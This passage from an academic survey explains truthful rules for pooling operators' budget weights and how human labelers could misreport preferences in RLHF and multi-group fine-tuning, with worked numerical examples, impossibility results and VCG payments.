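According to *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026), no truthful rule that treats all goals alike can do this every time. The paper studies allocations that can be split into equal slices, one per operator, so that each slice goes only to goals that get no more than its operator wants. These allocations are the equilibria of a game in which each operator spends an equal slice of the budget. This game is another way to describe the mean rule.

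### Why a lie cannot help

An operator cannot gain by lying to move the phantoms, even though the phantoms depend on the reports. The proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps.

In the first step, the phantoms stay where honest reports would have put them. Each goal's weight is then an ordinary median with fixed phantoms, so a lie either leaves it unchanged or moves it away from the liar's ideal. When operator 1 reports (100, 0, 0), goal 2 falls from 33.3 to 16.7 and the other goals don't change. The result is then 16.7 further from her ideal, and the medians add up to 83.3 instead of 100.

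The phantoms then rise until the medians add up to 100 again, which adds 16.7 points across the three goals. Even if all of these points brought the result closer to her ideal, they would only make up for the first step, and 6.7 of them go to goal 3, where she wants no weight.

In general, if the first step changes the median for goal $j$ by $y_j$, it increases the liar's distance by $\sum_j |y_j|$. In the second step, all the medians move in the same direction or stay still, so their total movement is $|\sum_j y_j|$, which is at most $\sum_j |y_j|$. A lie therefore never reduces the distance, whatever the others report and whatever schedule the phantoms follow.

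### When some points matter more than others

The proof assumes that a point gained on one goal fully compensates for a point lost on another, which may not be true for an operator who cares more about some goals than others. Suppose that operator 1 still wants (50, 50, 0), but minds a missing point on goal 1 more than three times as much as a one-point error on another goal. She still has a single ideal, and results still get worse for her as they move away from it. But she now benefits from the lie in the table, because the 6.7 points she gains on goal 1 outweigh the 20 points she loses on the other two.

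In other cases, an operator has a reason to lie if she cares even slightly more about one goal than another. If one operator wants (80, 20, 0) and another wants (80, 0, 20), Independent Markets gives (60, 20, 20). The first operator can get (62, 18, 20) by reporting (82, 18, 0), or (80, 0, 20) by reporting (100, 0, 0). All three results are 40 points from her ideal, so on the L1 measure she has no reason to lie. But if she cares slightly more about goal 1 than about goal 2, she prefers either of the results she can get by lying.

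The smaller of these lies comes from *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to make a different point. The paper considers people who judge a result by whichever goal gets the smallest fraction of its ideal share. If the first operator is honest, her main goal gets 60 of the 80 points she wants for it, or 75 per cent, and the lie raises this to 77.5 per cent. Such preferences seem natural when every goal needs some minimum attention. Someone who wants (10, 40, 50) might find (0, 45, 55) unacceptable because it drops the first goal completely, although its L1 distance from the ideal is only 20.

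For people with these preferences, Brandt and colleagues recommend the Nash product rule, which picks the split that maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction. For such people the rule is efficient and fair, and even groups can't gain by lying together. The right rule therefore depends on operators' preferences, and no rule works for all of them. Brandt and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhou that covers all continuous, convex preferences, where convex roughly means that people never mind a compromise between two results they like equally. Under the theorem, a strategyproof rule for such preferences is a dictatorship if its results can vary in at least two dimensions, as they must in any useful division among three goals.

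L1 distance also ignores any order among the options. Suppose operators divide an assistant's answers among four lengths. Someone who wants only the shortest would probably prefer all answers to be the second shortest rather than the longest, but the distance from their ideal is 200 in both cases. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) considers rules that preserve certainty, which roughly means that if everyone puts all their weight on the same group of options, the result does too. With four or more ordered options, only dictatorships among these rules are truthful both for people who judge by L1 distance and for people who care about the order.

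### Distance from the mean

The honest mean is a natural benchmark for fairness because it gives each operator control of an equal share of the budget. Truthful rules can produce allocations far from it. Suppose two operators want everything spent on goal 1 and two want an equal split among three goals. The honest mean is (66.7, 16.7, 16.7), but every moving-phantom mechanism gives (33.3, 33.3, 33.3), which is exactly what the second pair wanted.

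Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, measured the largest L1 distance from the mean that each rule allows. With two goals, evenly spaced phantoms keep this distance to at most 50 points, and no truthful rule can guarantee a smaller one. With three goals, the largest distance under Independent Markets is at least 68.6 points. Their rule, Piecewise Uniform, limits it to about 66.7, which is essentially the best possible for a moving-phantom rule.

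Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2023), in *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation*, looked at the gap on each goal separately. They designed the Ladder mechanism, in which each phantom starts to move only when the one above it has risen by $100/n$ points. With $m$ goals, no goal's share differs from its mean by more than

$$50 - \frac{50}{m}$$

points, and no goal gets more than 25 points above its mean.

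For several years, nobody knew whether truthful rules outside the moving-phantom class could do better. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues found the first convincing examples of such rules in *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024). One type runs a moving-phantom mechanism, caps any goal that gets more than a set share, and spreads the excess evenly over the others. If the cap is 50%, a goal gets only half the effort even when every operator wants it to get all of it.

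But de Berg and colleagues also proved that leaving the moving-phantom class doesn't help with fairness. For any truthful rule that treats operators alike, treats goals alike and responds without jumps, some set of honest reports leads to a result at least this far from the mean:

| Number of goals | Gap on one goal | Total L1 distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 |
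| 10 | 45 | 90 |

The Ladder mechanism achieves the figures for a single goal, but the known guarantees for total distance are much weaker with many goals. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the worst case for both Independent Markets and Piecewise Uniform approaches 200, the largest distance possible.

### Many small goals

Independent Markets does especially badly when some operators care about many small goals. Suppose four operators want all the points to go to goal 1, and a fifth wants 10 points for each of ten other goals. In the voting game, the first four have only one goal to spend credits on, so goal 1 collects four credits. The fifth operator spends one credit on each of the other ten goals, and so spends ten of the 14 credits.

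| Rule | Goal 1 | Other ten goals together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of honest reports | 80 | 20 |
| Independent Markets | 28.6 | 71.4 |
| Ladder | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| Maximum total satisfaction | 100 | 0 |

If the ten small goals were a single goal, Independent Markets would give it 20 points. An operator who can't gain by misreporting weights might therefore gain by persuading the designer to split a favourite goal into ten. The proof of truthfulness doesn't cover this, because it assumes a fixed list of goals.

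The rule in the last row of the table is also a moving-phantom mechanism, in which the phantoms move one at a time. It minimises the sum of operators' distances from the result and is the only efficient rule in the class. But as with the plain median, the result may not reflect the priorities of even a large minority. Independent Markets is proportional but not efficient. In the earlier example with two operators, it gives (60, 20, 20), although both operators would prefer (80, 10, 10). Brandt and colleagues prove that with more than two goals and L1 preferences, no rule is truthful, efficient and proportional.

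Cembrano and colleagues calculate how much total satisfaction a group may have to give up for proportionality. They measure an operator's satisfaction by the overlap between the result and the operator's ideal, adding up the smaller of the two figures for each goal. Suppose three of nine operators want everything spent on goal 1 and the other six each want everything spent on a different goal. Giving goal 1 the whole budget produces 300 points of satisfaction, whereas the proportional split produces 167, so the first total is 1.8 times the second. In the worst case, the best total exceeds a proportional rule's total by a factor of at least

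$$\frac{n}{2\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

which is 1.8 for nine operators and about 5.3 for a hundred. Their new moving-phantom mechanism, UtilProp, is proportional and never does worse than this. It also produces at least as much total satisfaction as every earlier rule that is both truthful and proportional, whatever the reports. Independent Markets is easier to explain, but an organisation that can let a computer do the work has little other reason to choose it.

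### Rounding the result

Some budgets come in whole units, such as machines or weekly time slots. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) shows that applying several standard rounding methods to the Independent Markets result gives operators a reason to lie. The paper avoids this by moving the phantoms in whole steps, one phantom on one goal at a time, and accepting only reports in whole units. If operators can report fractions but the result must be in whole units, every truthful rule that can produce all possible results is a dictatorship.

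### Limiting what a lie can gain

A designer can limit how much operators gain by lying, rather than rule out profitable lies. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, study a simpler case, in which operators report only which goals they approve of, and each wants those goals to get as much total weight as possible. Even in this case, an earlier theorem shows that a truthful and efficient rule must sometimes give no weight to any of an operator's approved goals.

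Aziz and colleagues measure how far a rule falls short of truthfulness by its incentive ratio, the largest factor by which anyone can increase their satisfaction by lying. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. Suppose seven operators divide 100 points among goals, and each operator's satisfaction is the number of points given to goals they approve of. Two approve of a, three of a and b, one of b and c, and one of c. A rule that helps the worst-off first gives 50 points each to a and c, so everyone's satisfaction is 50. If the operator who approves of b and c reports only b, the rule gives each goal a third of the points. Her satisfaction rises to 66.7, or 4/3 of what it was, because c still gets a share on the strength of its other supporter's report.

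For this rule, the incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of goals, and for two others it grows with the number of operators. The Nash product rule has a ratio of 2 regardless of the number of goals or operators. Aziz and colleagues prove that no rule with the Nash product rule's strongest fairness property can have a lower ratio. In their simulations, someone could gain by lying under the Nash product rule in almost every case, but the gain was never large.

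A ratio of 2 is a loose guarantee, since it would let an operator turn 40 points into 80. It also covers only one liar at a time, so many small lies can add up. But it holds for any concave satisfaction function, roughly one where each extra point given to a goal is worth no more than the last, and this includes both the overlap measure and the smallest-fraction measure. A designer who doesn't trust the L1 assumption could therefore use the Nash product rule and accept some lying, although operators would have to report how they value every possible split, not just their favourite one.

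### What an organisation would have to believe

The participants in Karlsruhe had L1 preferences because the experimenters paid them according to that distance. Real operators would need to have those preferences without being paid for them. They would have to consider a shortfall of five points on one goal exactly as bad as a shortfall of five on another or an excess of five on a third, and losing a goal's last five points no worse than losing its first five.

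The assumption that operators judge a result by its L1 distance from their ideal weights is most plausible when the weights divide something countable, such as computing time, and no goal is essential. It is much less plausible when a system uses the weights in a formula to choose its actions. A change of five points may then not affect what the system does, or may reverse an important decision, so operators who care about the system's behaviour would have no reason to judge a result by this distance.

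Before choosing a rule, an organisation could test whether L1 distance describes its operators' preferences by showing each operator pairs of results that are equally far from their ideal by that measure. If someone who wants (50, 30, 20) clearly prefers (40, 40, 20) to (50, 40, 10), L1 distance doesn't describe that person's preferences.

The organisation also has to believe that operators won't coordinate. The two operators who want (80, 20, 0) and (80, 0, 20) can both report (80, 10, 10), and Independent Markets will then produce that division. Each ends up 20 points from their ideal instead of 40, and their measured disagreement falls from 40 to 0.

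Some operators would probably still misreport even without coordinating, as participants did in laboratory tests of simpler median rules. In the first example, operator 1 could report (60, 40, 0) instead of (50, 50, 0) without changing the result. Operators may also find it harder to see why honest reporting is safe when the phantoms move.

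## Strategic labelers in reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF depends on labelers, the people who compare pairs of responses. Developers use their choices to fit the reward model, which gives every response $y$ a score $r(y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}},$$

so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most likely.

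The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised case, according to Halpern and colleagues, the new probability of each response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its original probability and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2. With a $\beta$ of 10, the better one becomes about seven times as likely as the other. A labeler who can shift a score slightly may therefore change the system's behaviour a great deal.

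### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when labelers differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, which it calls hidden context. In its example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. In some comparisons, customers indicate whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

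Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 per cent of students with low incomes and minus 1 point to each of the others. Its average value is 1.2 points, but it wins only 20 per cent of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because people's choices don't show how much they care.

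Pooling labelers' comparisons ranks responses as a Borda count would. A response's Borda score here is the average probability that a labeler prefers it to another response. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from earlier work on this voting rule that labelers have an incentive to misreport, but they didn't test whether labelers act on it.

The earlier example of burying shows how the incentive works. Three labelers rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. The two who prefer B can answer every question honestly except the one that compares A with C, where they claim that C is better:

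| | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Two labelers bury A | 60% | 70% | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although the lie was about a different pair of responses. Burying works best when poor responses are common. If the developers draw A and B equally often for comparison, this lie succeeds only if they draw C more than a fifth of the time.

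Many developers keep only the majority label for each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. In the example, the lie would fail because three of the five labelers still prefer A to C. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that other lies can still succeed under this rule.

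Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores, wider where labelers seem to disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. The unexplained variation is one measure of disagreement, and strategic labels would distort it. In the example above, all five labelers really prefer A to C, but after the lie they appear to be split three to two.

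Judging responses by the low end of the range can also make a system more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with another version of their reward model, it scored a harmful response above a safe one for 13 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 25 per cent for a standard reward model. But a strategic labeler might exploit this caution by making a rival response look controversial.

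### How one labeler can ruin the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models labelers who try to influence the system. There are $k$ labelers, and each response has $d$ features, such as accuracy or formality. As in the Moral Machine model, each labeler has a weight for every feature, and her reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. She compares $n$ pairs of responses chosen by the developer. A strategic labeler invents false weights and answers as though they were her own. She cares about the final policy, the system's rule for choosing responses, while the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labelers.

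A labeler who only picks between two responses can still exaggerate, because more consistent answers count as stronger preferences. Suppose two responses differ only in formality, by 0.3. A labeler with a weight of 1 on formality picks the more formal response about 57 per cent of the time, while a labeler with a weight of 10 picks it about 95 per cent of the time.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how much damage misreporting can do to Pessimistic Social Welfare, a research method that estimates each labeler's weights separately and looks for the policy with the highest total reward. In an example that fits their construction, there are eleven labelers, and no weight can be higher than 10. Ten labelers have a weight of 1 on accuracy and care about nothing else. Labeler 1 has a weight of 1 on mentions of her favourite author, and nobody cares about formality.

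| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0 |
| Mentions of the author | 0 | 0.1 |
| Formality | 0 | 0.995 |
| **Total reward if everyone is honest** | **9.90** | **0.10** |
| **Total reward if labeler 1 claims a weight of 10 on formality** | **9.90** | **9.95** |

Labeler 1's lie makes the system choose policy B. She gains 0.1, and the true total falls from 9.90 to 0.10. Exaggerating her real interest wouldn't have worked, since even a weight of 10 on the author would have given policy B a total of only 1. Her false report also gives no hint of what she wants.

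This example depends on the other ten labelers caring only weakly. If their weights were also 10, policy A would total 99 and the lie would fail. It would also fail if the method scaled every labeler's weight vector to the same length, as Feffer and colleagues do in their model, but that would hide real differences in how much people care. Pooling the labels would limit the damage too. If all eleven labelers answered the same questions, no single labeler could change any Borda score by more than about 9 percentage points.

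Under methods that protect the worst-off labeler, a labeler can gain from a different lie, which is to understate how much she benefits from a policy she likes less. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that maximizes the reward of the least satisfied labeler. Suppose policy A scores 0.5 on each of two features, and policy B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with a weight of 1, and labeler 2 has a weight of 0.5 on each. Policy A gives both of them 0.5, whereas policy B gives labeler 2 only 0.375, so the method chooses A. But if labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, her reward from A appears to be 0. The lowest reward is then higher under B, so the method chooses B, and labeler 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

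### The most that a strategyproof method can guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For five labelers, the limit is 20 per cent, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it.

The proof treats RLHF as an election. It gives each response its own feature, so labelers can rank the responses in any order. Every labeler values her favourite at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof RLHF method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. By Gibbard's 1978 theorem, such a rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

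Suppose that five labelers have different favourites but share a second choice. The shared choice would give them a total reward of almost 5. A dictator would pick their own favourite, for a total of about 1. Rules with two fixed options don't solve this, because there can be so many possible second choices that the two options almost never include the shared one.

This is the same weakness random dictatorship showed earlier, when it failed to select a compromise. Most groups will do better than the worst case. For example, if everyone has the same favourite, any dictator will choose it. If rewards are never negative, drawing a labeler at random always achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare on average, since each labeler has a $1/k$ chance of getting her favourite.

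### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To do better than $1/k$, Kleine Buening and colleagues make an additional assumption about which policies are possible. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.)

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make her answers most likely.
2. Around this estimate, mark out a confidence region containing all the weights that her answers leave plausible.
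3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Judge each policy by the plausible median under which it does worst, and choose the policy that does best on this test.

The last step makes the algorithm pessimistic, which prevents the system from choosing a policy that looks good only because the labelers saw few relevant comparisons. In the example with eleven labelers, if there is enough data to estimate the weights exactly, the median weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. The system therefore chooses policy A whether or not labeler 1 lies.

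The additional assumption is that the attainable feature values form a hyperrectangle, meaning the system can combine any attainable level of one feature with any attainable level of the others. It can then maximise every feature with a positive median weight and minimise every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so claiming a weight of 10 has the same effect as claiming a weight of 1.

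Estimation errors bring back a small incentive to exaggerate. Suppose formality can range from −1 to 1, and the labeler with the median weight has a true weight of 0.1. If her answers leave a margin of error of 0.3, her weight could plausibly be anything from −0.2 to 0.4. Because that range includes both negative and positive weights, the algorithm cautiously sets formality to 0. If she answers as though her weight were 1, the plausible range becomes 0.7 to 1.3, and the algorithm sets formality to 1. But she gains only 0.1, because she cares little about formality.

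Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, labeler $i$ gains no more from lying than

$$C \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $d$, $k$ and $n$ are again the numbers of features, labelers and comparisons per labeler, $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and $C$ is a constant. The quantity $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the policies that the system might choose. It is large if, for instance, few of the pairs she saw differed in formality. She can't influence it, because the developer chooses the pairs. Four times as many comparisons would halve the bound.

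But the constant can be very large. It includes the factor $2 + e^{-S} + e^{S}$, where $S$ is the upper limit on the size of a labeler's reward for a response. This factor is about 5 when $S$ is 1, but about 22,000 when $S$ is 10, the value in the example with eleven labelers.

There is a similar bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best average reward:

$$C_1 \sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C_2\, k\, \kappa^* \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

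$C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly a labeler's comparisons cover the best policy, taking the labeler with the worst coverage. The $C_1$ term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean, and the $C_2$ term is the loss from estimating weights from limited data. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. Ignoring the logarithms, halving both would require four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each.

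The bound also relies on the median weights approaching the mean weights as the number of labelers grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume only that the labelers' weights are drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails, which doesn't guarantee this. In the Pell Grant example, the mean weight is 1.2 but the median is −1 however many students take part, so the algorithm would leave the grant out.

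Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that their bound on lost welfare still holds if labelers exaggerate their weights without changing the signs. The system may therefore work well even when the reports are a poor measure of how much labelers disagree. Two labelers whose true weights are 0.1 and 0.2 could report 1 and 5, which would make the difference between them look 40 times as large as it is.

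### When goals compete

The assumption of a hyperrectangle is reasonable for features that can vary independently, such as the tone of a response and whether it uses headings. It fails when goals trade off against each other. Suppose an assistant can make each answer either thorough or brief, and three labelers value these qualities as follows:

| | Thoroughness | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler 1 | 5 | 6 |
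| Labeler 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Labeler 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Median if everyone is honest | 5 | 4 |
| Median if labeler 1 reports 3 for thoroughness | 3 | 4 |
| Total true value | 15 | 12 |

If everyone is honest, the medians favour thorough answers, which also have the higher total value. But labeler 1 prefers brief answers, and she can get them by understating how much she values thoroughness. If the available options formed a hyperrectangle, she would have no reason to do this, because the system could give everyone answers that were both thorough and brief.

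A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by treating two competing goals as opposite ends of one feature, such as length. This doesn't work for three goals that share a fixed amount of effort, because the possible divisions of that effort form a triangle, which no linear redefinition of the features can turn into a rectangle. A reward that is linear in length also implies that everyone wants answers as long or as short as possible, but many people want something in between.

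The usual penalty for drifting from the original model causes another difficulty, because it makes the size of the median weight affect how far the system moves, even if the features are independent. Suppose three labelers have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on formality. The middle labeler can raise the median from 0.5 to 0.9 by exaggerating, which makes the assistant more formal. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantees don't cover training with this penalty, and they leave restricted policies and non-linear rewards to future work. They tested none of this on real labelers or in simulations.

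### Honesty when one side has priority

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a quite different setting with only two parties. A developer, the Owner, selects the outputs it prefers and retrains the AI model on them. The Public then selects from the new outputs, for example by upvoting or sharing them, and its selections join the data for the next round. This process repeats forever. The paper proves that neither party can improve its long-run result by misrepresenting its preferences in its selections, whatever the other party does.

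One likely reason is that how strongly a party prefers an output stops mattering when the process repeats endlessly. An output that a party likes even slightly less than its favourites becomes rarer every round until it disappears, so exaggerating the difference does not change the outcome.

The other likely reason is that the Owner has priority. Only the Owner's favourites can remain, and the Public's preferences decide which of them do. If the two parties share any favourites, only the shared ones remain. The Owner therefore always gets an output it likes best, and the Public can do no better than choose honestly among the Owner's favourites.

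This is close to a dictatorship and ignores compromises in the same way. If output X is worth 1 to the Owner and 0 to the Public, Y is worth 0 to the Owner and 1 to the Public, and M is worth 0.9 to both, only X remains.

Falahati and colleagues attribute the Owner's power to moving first, but it also depends on the assumption that the model's next outputs match the Owner's selection exactly. If both parties' selections carried over in full and each party chose from a large pool, the output with the highest total reward would survive, which is M with 1.8. But the Owner could then get X by acting as though all its rewards were ten times as large, which would raise X's total to 10 and M's to 9.9.

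The researchers programmed both parties' preferences in their experiments, which included retraining GPT-2, a small language model. The experiments therefore don't show whether real people would select honestly.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make honesty safe by letting people vote separately on each question. They assume that the system will face a known mix of questions, each with two possible answers, and that people's rewards are linear in the features of those answers. They then describe the system by its impact on people's welfare instead of by its internal parameters. This impact is

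$$\psi = \text{average over questions } z \text{ of } \alpha_z \left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\alpha_z$ lists how the features of one answer differ from those of the other, and $p_z$ is the probability that the system gives that answer. A system that tosses a coin every time has an impact of zero. To find one person's welfare, one multiplies each entry in $\psi$ by that person's weight on the feature and adds up the results.

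Because this welfare is an average over questions, the group can settle each question without affecting how people want to vote on the others. The researchers call this voting by issues. Each person reports only which answer they prefer, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the system less likely to give it. As in a majority vote between two options, people therefore never gain by voting against the answer they prefer.

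Voting by issues doesn't require a hyperrectangle. In the example of thorough and brief answers, labelers 1 and 3 would both vote honestly for brevity and win by two votes to one. But the total true value would be 12 instead of 15, because the votes don't measure how strongly labeler 2 prefers thorough answers.

One version of the rule draws a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the overall impact of this random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as desired, without storing a separate model for each person. But random dictatorship may do badly when a minority has much stronger preferences than everyone else. In the Pell Grant example, the assistant would show the information 20 per cent of the time, for an average value of 0.24 points. Deciding by coin toss whether to show it would give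 0.6, and always showing it would give 1.2.

Random dictatorship can't guarantee any fixed share of the best welfare when welfare is measured relative to a coin toss. The $1/k$ guarantee doesn't apply because it requires rewards that are never negative, and here a policy worse than a coin toss has negative welfare. The researchers also simulated the rule with real choices about kidneys, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, which they assumed were honest, and found no losses as extreme as the worst case.

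They also show that ordinary pooled RLHF can itself be strategyproof, which seems to contradict the example of burying. Their result assumes that labelers always pick the answer they prefer, without random errors, and that the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these conditions, if a labeler who prefers B falsely says that C is better than A, the effect on her welfare is the same as if the system gave C instead of A more often, which makes her worse off because she actually prefers A to C.

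The lie helped in the earlier example because the system then picked the highest-scoring of all three responses, so lowering A's score let B win. Real RLHF also pushes a model towards high-scoring responses, so the incentive to lower rivals' scores probably increases with $\beta$. Random errors create another incentive to misreport, because a labeler who honestly picks her preferred answer only 73 per cent of the time would have more influence if she picked it every time.

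### Evidence from real labelers

None of these papers measures strategic labeling in a deployed training pipeline. Wojtowicz and colleagues write that misreporting is "not a major issue" for chatbots and other present AI platforms, but expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. They give no data on how often it happens. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem in the field.

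Paid labelers probably do little strategic misreporting, because most of them likely have no personal stake in how the model answers, don't know what the others chose, and supply only a small share of the data. Customers who rate an assistant they use every day have more reason to misreport, and so do five departments that train a shared assistant. In a group that small, each member's answers also matter.

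A developer could look for burying by including comparisons in which one response is clearly worse. A careless labeler would make mistakes on all kinds of pairs, whereas a strategic one would make them mainly when the better response was a strong rival to her favourite. The developer would have to record who gave each label. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm also requires this record, since it estimates each labeler's weights separately. Other researchers have proposed charging labelers for their influence, or giving more weight to those who prove accurate.

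## Charging groups for their influence on a shared language model

Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm discourages lying by using medians, which can ignore operators who care unusually strongly. A provider that can charge money can instead use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments. The provider picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each party for the loss its report causes the others.

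For example, three teams might share an assistant with two settings, Fast and Careful. Fast is worth 5 to team 1, and Careful is worth 3 to team 2 and 4 to team 3. If everyone reports honestly, Careful wins by 7 to 5. Without team 2, Fast would have won by 5 to 4, so team 2's report lowers the other teams' total value by 1, and team 2 pays 1. Without team 3, Fast would have won by 5 to 3, so team 3 pays 2.

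| | Team 1 claims 5 (honest) | Team 1 claims 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning setting | Careful, 7 to 5 | Fast, 10 to 7 |
| Team 1 pays | 0 | 7 |
| Team 2 pays | 1 | 0 |
| Team 3 pays | 2 | 0 |
| Team 1's true value minus its charge | 0 | −2 |

If team 1 claims 10, it gets Fast but pays 7 for something worth 5. Team 2 doesn't gain by claiming less, either. It pays 1 whenever Careful wins, whether it claims 3 or 30. If it claims less than 1, Fast wins, and team 2 saves 1 but loses a setting worth 3.

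The same reasoning works for any number of parties and outcomes. After paying, a party is left with the total value of the outcome to everyone, minus what the others could have had without that party. The party cannot change the second amount, and the provider maximises the first as long as the party is honest, so VCG is strategyproof. Gibbard's theorem does not apply because VCG restricts preferences, working only if a payment of 2 exactly cancels a gain of 2 for everybody.

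Sometimes a dishonest report does as well as an honest one, though. Team 1 could claim anything from 0 to just under 7 without changing the setting or its own charge, so it can distort measured disagreement, as non-pivotal voters can under the median rule.

### A model trained for several groups

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing language model. The paper considers a provider whose customers are departments of one company, or hospitals in one city, that want slightly different things but can't each afford their own model. A revised version appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

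Each group $i$ reports a reward model and its number of members, $w_i$. A member's value for a trained model $\theta$, written $v_i(\theta)$, is the average reward of the responses it produces. The provider looks for the model that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta),$$

where $D(\theta)$ is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Rewards can't be negative, and the provider scales every reward model the same way, so that either its highest reward is 1 or its rewards add up to 1. A group therefore gains nothing by multiplying its rewards by ten. But it can claim more members than it has, or understate the reward for the response it likes least. Sun and colleagues prove that, without charges, some understatement of this kind always benefits the group, whatever the other groups report, if the group likes some responses more than others and gives every response a reward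 above zero. If its lowest reward is already zero, their proof needs a further condition, which they argue is very likely to hold. The abstract of an earlier version of *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* made a stronger claim, that honesty without payments is "a strictly dominated strategy" under a wide range of training rules.

A small example shows how much a group can gain by misreporting. Two groups have one member each, and the starting model gives responses X and Y with equal probability. Group 1's rewards are 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y, and group 2's are 0.2 and 0.8. With the usual penalty and a training strength $\beta$ of 2, the trained model gives X 40 per cent of the time if both groups report honestly. If group 1 instead reports rewards of 1 and 0, the model gives X 69 per cent of the time.

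| | Group 1 honest | Group 1 reports (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of X | 40% | 69% |
| True value to group 1 | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| Charge to group 1 | 0.036 | 0.236 |
| Value minus charge | 0.425 | 0.340 |

Without the charge, group 2 would have the same reason to polarise its report to 0 and 1. The model would then give X half the time, and the distance between the two reports would be twice the true distance.

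### The charge and its alternatives

The charges in the table come from Sun and colleagues' formula. Let $W_{-i}(\theta)$ be the training objective without group $i$'s value, that is, the other groups' total value minus the penalty. If $\theta$ is the model trained on all the reports and $\theta_{-i}$ is the model that the provider would have trained without group $i$, then group $i$ pays

$$W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta).$$

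Unlike the ordinary VCG payment, this one includes the penalty. In the example, group 1's honest report lowers group 2's value by about 0.102. It also keeps the model closer to its starting point, which reduces the penalty by 0.066. Group 1 therefore pays the difference, 0.036.

Sun and colleagues prove that this charge makes the mechanism strategyproof for both reward models and group sizes. The charge is never negative, and an honest group never pays more than the trained model is worth to it. But the group can still be worse off than if nobody had trained the model. Group 1 ends up with 0.425 after paying, compared with 0.5 from the untrained model at no charge. It does better by taking part than by letting group 2 train the model alone, which would leave it with 0.393.

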